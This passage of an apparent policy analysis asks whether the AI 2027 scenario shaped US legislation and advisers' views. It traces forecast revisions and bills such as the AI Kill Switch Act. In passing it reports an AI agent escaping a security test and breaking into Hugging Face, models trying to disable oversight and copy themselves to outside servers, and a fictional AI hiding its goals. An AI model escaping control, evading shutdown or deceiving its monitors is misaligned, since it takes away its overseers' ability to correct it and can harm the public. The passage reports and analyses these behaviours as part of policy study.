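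Alexander also wrote in Astral Codex Ten that voters should treat Plan A as a "floor." When a politician proposes to ban data centers or cut safety rules to compete with China, he suggested, voters can ask where that would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

Sun objected that a detailed story can also make one future look inevitable, and Kokotajlo agreed that events were extremely unlikely to follow AI 2027 exactly. He wanted other people to write competing scenarios for readers to compare, but a contest the team held drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. He worried more that AI companies would quote AI 2027 to raise money and to justify cutting corners because of China. He thought they would find an excuse without it, though he admitted the worry kept him up at night "a bit." A congressional aide who wanted more money for the race with China could likewise find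 support in the first half of the story.

### Sanders and the September briefing

Searches have found no report that Kokotajlo has met Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders would be an obvious senator for him to meet, since he has talked about loss of control of AI since July 2025 and seeks out researchers who study it. They could have met without leaving a record in Washington, as Sanders has also discussed AI elsewhere, including at Stanford University in February 2026.

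Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators, scheduled for 16 September 2026. The Next Web reported in advance that Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra would speak, that they would have an hour with the senators, and that the subjects would include a pause in AI development. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. At the Senate's AI forums in 2023, by contrast, technology executives had told senators which rules they could accept. Because the report came out before the briefing, it doesn't show how many senators attended or what they heard. Its list of speakers also doesn't rule out that Sanders or his staff had read AI 2027.

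Still, Sanders did not need the scenario to get his colleagues' attention. Semafor reported that the briefing followed recent AI security incidents, and Sanders told reporters he wanted to discuss the one that began with the break-in at Hugging Face. Hinton and Tegmark were prominent critics of the industry long before AI 2027. Cotra had investigated the break-in, so she could tell the senators about AI agents that had already escaped their developers' control.

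## White House advisers' responses and the forecast's revised dates

Sriram Krishnan is the only White House adviser known to have responded to AI 2027 by name. Krishnan, a former technology executive and venture capitalist, was the senior policy adviser for AI. He apparently posted his reaction in November 2025, after Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Gary Marcus, who had dismissed AI 2027 from the start, described the post in his newsletter, writing that Krishnan was angry that someone had sold him "a bill of goods."

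That is Marcus's paraphrase, and it does not make clear what Krishnan objected to. He may have believed the date himself, or been tired of hearing it from people who wanted regulation. His own view of the race with China did not depend on the date. At a conference on 17 September 2025, he said that the race covers chips, models and applications, and that the aim is for most of the world to use American ones, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). That contest for customers would continue whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2035, whereas in AI 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent race to build superintelligence first.

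### Sacks and the "Doomer narratives"

On 9 August 2025, David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto and a co-host of *All-In*, declared on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong," according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In the narratives he described, the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a "godlike superintelligence." AI 2027 describes roughly this sequence, but so does I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s, and Sacks did not attribute the narratives to any author. His post is therefore a response to forecasts like AI 2027, but weak evidence that he had read AI 2027 itself.

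Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on an economics blog, reprinted Sacks's reasons. He said the leading models were scoring similarly on tests, and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible once one had achieved a rapid takeoff. Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, whereas the narratives had predicted a single all-knowing system. He acknowledged strong progress and called the situation "Goldilocks," with five American companies competing hard, though he added that this could change. Fortune (2025) placed him near the middle of the debate, between Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, and Amodei.

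None of this contradicts AI 2027, which also has companies close together at that stage. In its entry for early 2026, several public models, including one that anyone can download, match or exceed Agent-0, an earlier OpenBrain model. OpenBrain pulls ahead in late 2026, and AI does not take over AI research until 2027. Sacks's point about overtaking would be a better test of the scenario after that. If rivals still overtook one another once AI systems were doing most of the research, the scenario would be wrong about how a lead grows.

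Sacks kept making this argument after the authors had pushed their dates later. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, and Fortune (2026) wrote that he equated calls for better safety measures with willingly abandoning the race.

Sacks, who co-hosted *All-In* and worked for the White House, rejected the idea of a rapid takeoff about three months before Krishnan's complaint. His posts also count against Marcus's claim that the White House took its cues from podcasts, including *All-In*, and that their hosts "were all in on AI 2027."

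### Ball and Kratsios

Dean Ball spent five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan. Searches find no statement by him that names AI 2027. After leaving, he told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive in under 20 years, and he called the use of AI for bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously."

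Ball shares some of the scenario's premises but draws different conclusions about government. The President in AI 2027 usually reacts late, with terrible results in one of the endings. Ball thinks a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive," because it should respond to impulses the public already has. He told 80,000 Hours that he mainly fears attempts to control the technology will lock society into a bad arrangement and create the world people hoped to avoid.

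Ball had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures by July 2026, when a senior administration official and a key adviser attacked his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Because he is a former official who now works at an AI company, his current statements are a poor guide to what the White House thinks.

Michael Kratsios directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy when AI 2027 came out. Searches found no statement by him about the scenario or rapid-takeoff forecasts.

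### Most likely year and midpoint

Whether the authors misled anyone depends on what they meant by 2027, which they called their modal year. The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year, and the median is the point by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. When a forecaster thinks AGI might come soon but might also take decades, the median usually falls later than the mode.

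| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% |
| 2028 | 20% | 55% |
| 2029 | 10% | 65% |
| 2030 | 8% | 73% |
| Later or never | 27% | |

The mode is 2027, which has a 25 percent chance, more than any other year. The median is 2028, when the running total passes 50 percent. This forecaster could honestly call 2027 the most likely year for AGI while giving a 65 percent chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of that year.

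If progress then disappoints and the forecaster moves 10 percentage points from 2027 to "later or never," the mode becomes 2028 and the median 2029, each one year later than before. A reporter who compared the old mode with the new median would report a two-year delay.

Real forecasts had the same lopsided shape. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, cited two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold. Their graphs peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031.

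Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024, and it was still 2027 a year later. In February 2025, shortly before publication, he moved it to 2028, mainly because Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had persuaded him that AI systems would need longer to get from high test scores to real programming work. Alexander disclosed the change on Astral Codex Ten on launch day, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated." He explained that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change." Since the others had later medians, he suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario," which means that about four in five of the futures they imagined would be slower.

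Few people who heard only the title would have known this. Even Lifland was relaxed about the distinction when he spoke to AXRP in August 2026. He said the team had written what they thought most likely, and that "we could debate" whether the dates were the median or the mode.

### How the dates moved

In the *Interesting Times* episode of 15 May 2025, Kokotajlo told a large audience that he was guessing "more like 2028 instead of 2027," and Douthat joked about an extra year of human civilization. Vance had skipped that episode.

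The authors' later estimates concern different milestones, which makes them easy to misread. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It does the programming involved in AI research as well as the best human, but faster, and it is cheap enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the rest of the research, follows in August, and superintelligence in December. The team later switched from the superhuman coder to an "automated coder," a somewhat lower bar. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

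| When stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |

On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings." They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their median estimates had been "somewhat longer."

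The note did not prevent the misunderstandings. In January 2026 several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, reported that the forecast had slipped into the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some reporters had compared the old mode with a new median, as in the invented example above. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, but measuring from the old mode of 2027 made the delay look a year longer. Some also attributed the dates on the group's new forecasting website to Kokotajlo, though they were based on Lifland's more cautious assumptions.

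The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, conceding that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions. The authors wrote to the publications, and the only one that replied denied making a mistake.

On 2 April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This forecast is separate from his earlier 2028 date for AGI, because an AI could replace programmers well before it matched people at everything else. The group delayed its next update to finish AI 2040. When that update appeared, the group described the dates as slightly earlier and the evidence behind them as noticeably better.

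By late 2026 the authors' forecast was close to their original scenario. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had reported on the pace of work inside Anthropic, and many forecasters moved their estimates earlier in response. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He presented this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, which implies that its authors thought the chance was higher. He also worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

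On 27 November, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower change. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave about 20 percent, and his median for full automation was 2040. Patel also wrote that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year," meaning 2027. The two statements about Kokotajlo are consistent if 2027 is again his most likely year, but "expects" could mean either his most likely year or his median. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, also published after the release of AI 2040, reported his odds of superintelligence by 2029 as about 50 percent.

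### Whether the forecast failed

Marcus, who had always given the scenario a very small chance of coming true, considered the postponement decisive. He argued that the country had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a myth. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quoted a milder critic, Malcolm Murray, who contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Murray said that AI systems would need far more real-world skills before anything like AI 2027 could happen.

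Marcus's verdict was premature because 2027 had not begun. In November 2025, the authors had changed only their estimate of the odds. He also overstated the change when he wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade. Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though," which is close to even odds. Marcus also wrote that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term, a claim that can be checked when the term ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50 percent has nearly the same deadline.

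The authors reply that they were never confident about 2027, and the text supports them. AI 2027 depicts AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans in a year, but warns that this could happen up to five times slower or faster. However, a forecast with such a wide range is hard to refute, and most readers will remember 2027 because the story is vivid and the date is in its title.

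A fairer test is to check the predictions that have already come due, and the authors have graded theirs. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a reader cited their score as evidence that the leading AI company's revenue had reached only 80 percent of what AI 2027 predicted. A reply, apparently from one of the authors, corrected this, explaining that the 80 percent was an average of the grades for revenue and valuation. Revenue was ahead of the forecast, which implies that the valuation was behind it. Both measure commercial success, so they are weak evidence about whether AI will automate research and no evidence about misalignment.

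Kokotajlo's earlier record gives some reason to take his dates seriously, though the assessment of that record comes from his co-author, Alexander. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the years to 2026, and Alexander listed its mistakes. A predicted wave of AI propaganda failed to appear. Kokotajlo had also expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022.

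### What advisers did when the dates changed

AI 2027's forecast dates were pushed back in late 2025 and moved earlier again in April 2026, giving any adviser who relied on them reason to worry less and then more. No adviser is on record as reacting in both ways. Krishnan complained about the delay, but no statement by him about the return to earlier dates has surfaced. He had little time to make one in office, as he announced that he would leave at the end of June 2026. He gave no reason for leaving but said he wanted to help with "some of the large challenges facing America" related to AI, according to The Jerusalem Post.

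Sacks made the same argument before and after the authors moved their dates later. His reasons concerned competition among companies, which the revisions did not affect. Ball's estimate of under 20 years is broad enough to include every date in the table. Vance was still dismissing the worst case in September 2026, five months after the authors moved their dates earlier.

The clearest alarm from a government adviser came from outside the White House, from Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the federal government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) predicted much faster AI progress within a year or two and said that the world should probably slow down now. He warned that an out-of-control swarm of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.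 His evidence included the break-in at Hugging Face, which he thought had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover.

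## Bills and executive policy tested for the scenario's influence

Searches find no bill, executive order or agreement for which the responsible official has given AI 2027 as a reason. That doesn't rule out influence, because politicians rarely list everything they have read. Four questions narrow the possibilities for each measure:

- Does its text cite AI 2027, or has a sponsor named the scenario?
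- Did a sponsor have a documented encounter with it, such as reading it or meeting its authors?
- Does the measure contain something specific to the scenario that its drafters could hardly have found elsewhere?
- Is there a nearer cause, such as a recent event that the sponsor mentioned?

If a measure copied a specific detail from AI 2027, such as a committee of executives and officials that votes on whether a company may keep using a model, that would be nearly as strong evidence of influence as a citation. When a measure has a more immediate cause, such as a real accident, AI 2027 may still have contributed, since someone who had read it might react faster, but the scenario isn't needed to explain the measure.

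From the summer of 2026, sponsors could cite real events. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control order that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline for a time, because officials thought their safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic hacking. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a security test and compromised Hugging Face (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) linked proposals from both parties to fears of losing control of AI after the cyber incidents. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and at least 17 other groups urged Senate leaders to pass binding safety standards. They cited "this summer's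 wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts, and did not mention any forecast.

None of these events can explain a measure from 2025. Any direct effect of AI 2027 on policy should be easiest to see in that year, when the scenario was new and had less competition from other news.

### Two proposals from 2025

Raja Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act at the June 2025 hearing. According to the House transcript, it would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to people. Besides his film clip, he cited a recent report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before the company released AGI. *You get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that he had not yet introduced the bill, and later searches have found no bill by that name.

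The only hint of the scenario is the word "aligned," which AI researchers had used for years. The proposal also doesn't address the plot's central problem, that OpenBrain can't check Agent-4's values. A sponsor who had taken that lesson from AI 2027 would probably have asked for a way to check.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, unveiled the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. Captain Compliance's *Congress's AI Evaluation Act*, a blog post from a company that sells privacy software, describes the bill as a plan to rigorously test the most powerful AI systems so that the government can find risks before they become crises. The bill came six months after AI 2027 was published and almost ten months before OpenAI's disclosure, so its timing fits influence by the scenario better than that of any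 other bill in Congress.

But people had been asking for federal tests before then. Three months earlier, Mark Beall had asked Congress for a program to measure the risk of losing control of AI. A bipartisan House task force had recommended better AI evaluations in December 2024, before AI 2027 existed. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, recalled that recommendation at a January 2026 hearing (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Neither senator is documented to have encountered the scenario.

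S. 2938 has not become law, and Hawley has since turned to liability. In October 2026 he and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would apply the main federal computer crime law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Hawley's reason for the newer bill was that attacks were already happening. "These AI agents are committing cyberattacks," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

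### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2025, Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that do their own research, the central idea of AI 2027. On 23 July 2026, he and Ted Lieu introduced a bill to ensure that people could shut such systems down. This bill is the most obvious place to look for the scenario's influence on legislation.

#### What it would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to require certain AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent. It covers companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

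Under the bill, companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident." After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, the department could then order a response proportionate to the danger. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

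Covered incidents include an AI sabotaging an order to shut it down, an AI hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from the people monitoring it, and unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario," in which an AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

These definitions are the part of the bill closest to the plot of AI 2027. Agent-4 would meet two of them before it harmed anyone, because it has a goal OpenBrain never intended and hides this from the company's researchers.

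#### What the dates show

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) that the bill addressed problems caused by the OpenAI break-in and by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. News coverage put the break-in first, which was natural because OpenAI had disclosed it two days before.

The break-in can't have been the origin of the bill, though. The copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July, according to the company's August report. Lieu and Moran therefore had a full draft, including the definition of loss of control, before the public knew of the attack, though the disclosure gave them a good moment to introduce it.

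The order against Anthropic's models fits the dates better, because it came a month before the stamp, and it also fits the bill's contents. In the opinion article *AI already too powerful*, Lieu complained that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that offered "no graduated options" between doing nothing and a shutdown. The bill's main section provides for a graduated framework, with steps such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or going back to an earlier version. Lieu also cited White House restrictions on OpenAI's models, according to a Politico article that his office reposted as *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*.

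The bill's exceptions are further evidence that its drafters were not responding to the break-in. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's agent escaped during an internal evaluation of its hacking skills, so Broadband Breakfast asked in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) whether the bill would cover a similar incident. Lieu could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an agent inside another company's servers has left that environment. A court might agree, but someone drafting the bill in response to the break-in would have made this explicit.

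#### Whether the scenario lies behind it

Neither the bill nor the sponsors' announcement mentions AI 2027, and searches found no record of Lieu or Moran reading it or meeting its authors. Lieu attended the private Capitol meeting on AGI in September 2025, where he encountered similar ideas but not the scenario itself. The announcement lists five supporting organizations, including Beall's AI Policy Network but not the AI Futures Project. Moran had questioned Beall in 2025 and absolutely agreed with his answer, so Beall is a better-documented source for Moran's concern than anything Kokotajlo wrote.

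The definitions that fit Agent-4 also fit behavior reported in published research. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the bill by citing controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The shutdown requirement had already appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that California's legislature passed and the governor vetoed. LaCasse mentions that bill in the article that reports Lieu's renewed call for a federal version.

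The bill's omissions are the strongest evidence against the scenario's influence. It has no provision on AI systems that do AI research, the subject of Moran's question. Broadband Breakfast also reads it as covering only systems that companies offer to outsiders. In the scenario, OpenBrain never releases Agent-4, so the bill would not cover it on that reading. A broader reading might cover every large model owned by a company that sells access to some of them, and the department could revise the definitions each year. But a drafter with AI 2027 in mind is unlikely to have left the coverage of in-house models open to interpretation.

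Both sponsors also reject the slowdown for which the scenario's happier ending is named. Moran said at the launch that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should." On 8 October Lieu agreed with Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, that slowing AI down was not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie's reason was that China would not stop.

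The bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If that fails, he can try again from a stronger position, because House Democrats won the majority in November and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post.

### Bills closer to the plot

In August 2026 Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill on the subject of Moran's question, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing agency, to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. CAISI's evaluators could ask companies that have testing agreements with the agency how much research their AI does without human review.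 The announcement from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, warned that the most advanced systems "are not always the ones the public sees."

That closely resembles AI 2027, where Congress and the public don't know how fast OpenBrain's in-house models are improving. But Whitesides's office says the bill "responds directly" to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to help make it possible to control the pace of automated AI research. The office also cites the break-in. The bill's two main ideas were common inside AI companies by 2026, and the statement's signers knew of them from their own work.

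Moran and Whitesides have since become co-chairs of a House caucus on AI safety, along with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

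Bernie Sanders went further than any of them, proposing with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes safety rules. Sanders's office presents the proposal as holding companies to their own promises, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their models became too dangerous. MeriTalk dates the bill to 3 September, although Semafor reported a week later that Sanders was still planning it. If MeriTalk is right, Coxon's resignation came too late to have caused the bill.

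### The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, have not published their bill, and what is known of it comes from leaks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported that they were discussing a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask companies for proof of those steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could stop a model's release and that the draft would override state AI laws.

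LaCasse writes that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. But in the Semafor report on which this account relies, Gold describes a bill already in the works, so the resignation may have sped it up without causing it. OpenAI was pressing Congress to act the same week. Cruz described the subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats," which leaves out loss of control.

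Without a public text, borrowings from the scenario can't be checked, but the leaked provisions suggest it was not the source. Duties of care have long existed in American law, and a power to block releases would not have affected Agent-4, which never goes on sale. Searches find no record that any of the three senators encountered AI 2027.

The day after her first report, Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) that the senators differed over how far to go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session. Senators left for the pre-election recess without a comprehensive AI package. Democrats will hold the Senate 56–44 from January, so Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship. In *Priorities And Prospects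 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for safety rules but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

### The AI Action Plan and state laws

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, two months after Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Michael Kratsios told a congressional hearing that the plan's priorities were to remove barriers to innovation, secure energy dominance and export American technology. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained at the same hearing that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI."

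The Trump administration's AI plan opens by saying the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The administration could have got that idea from many sources other than the first half of AI 2027. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to companies that wanted contracts, chips and lighter regulation. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the AI war. OpenAI's submission to the officials preparing the plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office, more than two months before AI 2027 came out. Transformer has its own reasons to dislike the race, since its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, but that doesn't affect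 the dates of these events.

The plan also asks CAISI to evaluate the most advanced models, which would be useful to a government worried about an AI like the scenario's Agent-4. Obernolte traced the same goal to the December 2024 task force report. Vance, a senior member of the administration, is known to have read the scenario, but there is no evidence that he brought it into the drafting. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong," according to Transformer. By January 2026, Kratsios was reporting progress in carrying out the plan.

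The administration has also tried to override state AI laws with federal authority. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold billions of dollars in broadband funding. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

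Members of Congress have also proposed limiting state AI laws. A House draft from June 2026 would have frozen state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand.

Pre-emption has no obvious counterpart in AI 2027, and its supporters give other reasons for it. Kratsios argued that a patchwork of state laws favors the biggest companies, which can afford to comply with all of them. An official who took the scenario's dates seriously would have had reason to worry about the freeze, because it would have lasted until 2029 if Congress had passed it in 2026, and superintelligence arrives before then in both endings. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, made a similar objection without mentioning the scenario. "Three years is a lifetime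 in AI," he told a panel, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing," according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

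Like the voluntary accord, the Oversight Committee in AI 2027 brings executives and the White House together, but only the committee has the power to stop OpenBrain from using a particular model. The accord's more immediate causes are clear. The executives had spent September calling for restraint, and their companies' agents had been breaking into other people's computers. Two months later, the argument over binding rules continued. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits for all leading developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

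The White House said in September that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name does not show the scenario's influence, because the administration was by then using "superintelligence" for all AI. Before his trip to Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and creating a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

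Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The agreement would rule out removing people from these decisions, as the generals do in the scenario's race ending. But Vance had told Air Force graduates much the same thing months earlier, and generals who trusted an AI could comply while approving everything it suggested.

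The dialogue also lacks the verified agreement to slow down that Plan A depends on. In Shenzhen Trump said AI was "almost completely good," and he has declared that the United States opposes any global regulation that would control or stifle it. Transformer had mentioned an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments were considering official talks led by Bessent, so ordinary diplomacy explains much of what happened. The break-in at Hugging Face may have helped prompt the warning channel. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed a similar link for cases where an AI escapes control, comparing it to the Cold War hotline with Moscow, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

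### Results of the test

| Measure | Cites AI 2027 | Sponsor's documented encounter | Specific to the scenario | Nearer cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Act (announced June 2025) | None found | None found | Nothing | A film, the bunker report, Anthropic's experiments |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | None found | Vance had read it; his part in the plan is unknown | Nothing found | Industry lobbying and Trump's existing policy |
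| AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | None found | None found | Nothing reported | Earlier calls for federal testing |
| Pre-emption of state laws (from December 2025) | None found | Vance, in the same administration | Nothing | Complaints about a patchwork of laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | No | None found | Definitions fit Agent-4, but also laboratory tests | The order against Anthropic's models, then OpenAI's disclosure |
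| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (August 2026) | None found | None found | Close match on in-house AI research | The AI employees' statement and the break-in |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill (reported September 2026) | No public text | None found | Nothing reported | Agent incidents, Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's lobbying |
| White House accord (September 2026) | None found | Vance, in the same administration | Nothing | Executives' calls for restraint and the incidents |
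| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | None found | Vance, in the same administration | Nothing | Summit diplomacy and possibly the incidents |

### The case for indirect influence

AI 2027 may have made certain ideas easier for politicians to voice, an influence that these questions would not detect. In June 2025 Krishnamoorthi used a Hollywood film to introduce the idea of AI escaping human control. A year later two congressmen from opposite parties defined it in a bill. By then AI 2027 had reached a very large audience, including Vance and apparently some congressional aides. An aide who proposed a loss-of-control clause in 2026 risked less ridicule than one who had proposed it in 2024.

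On this account, the scenario prepared Washington to understand the break-in at Hugging Face. Many members of Congress saw an AI that had escaped its makers' control rather than another data breach, perhaps because they had already heard a story in which that happens.

The 13 July stamp is the best evidence for this view, because it shows that the drafters of the Kill Switch Act took loss of control seriously before an example appeared in the news. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had also proposed mandatory testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI's disclosure. AI 2027 may have influenced Whitesides's bill indirectly, through the 1,300 employees whose statement prompted it. The scenario was well known among people who work on AI, so some of the employees had probably read it.

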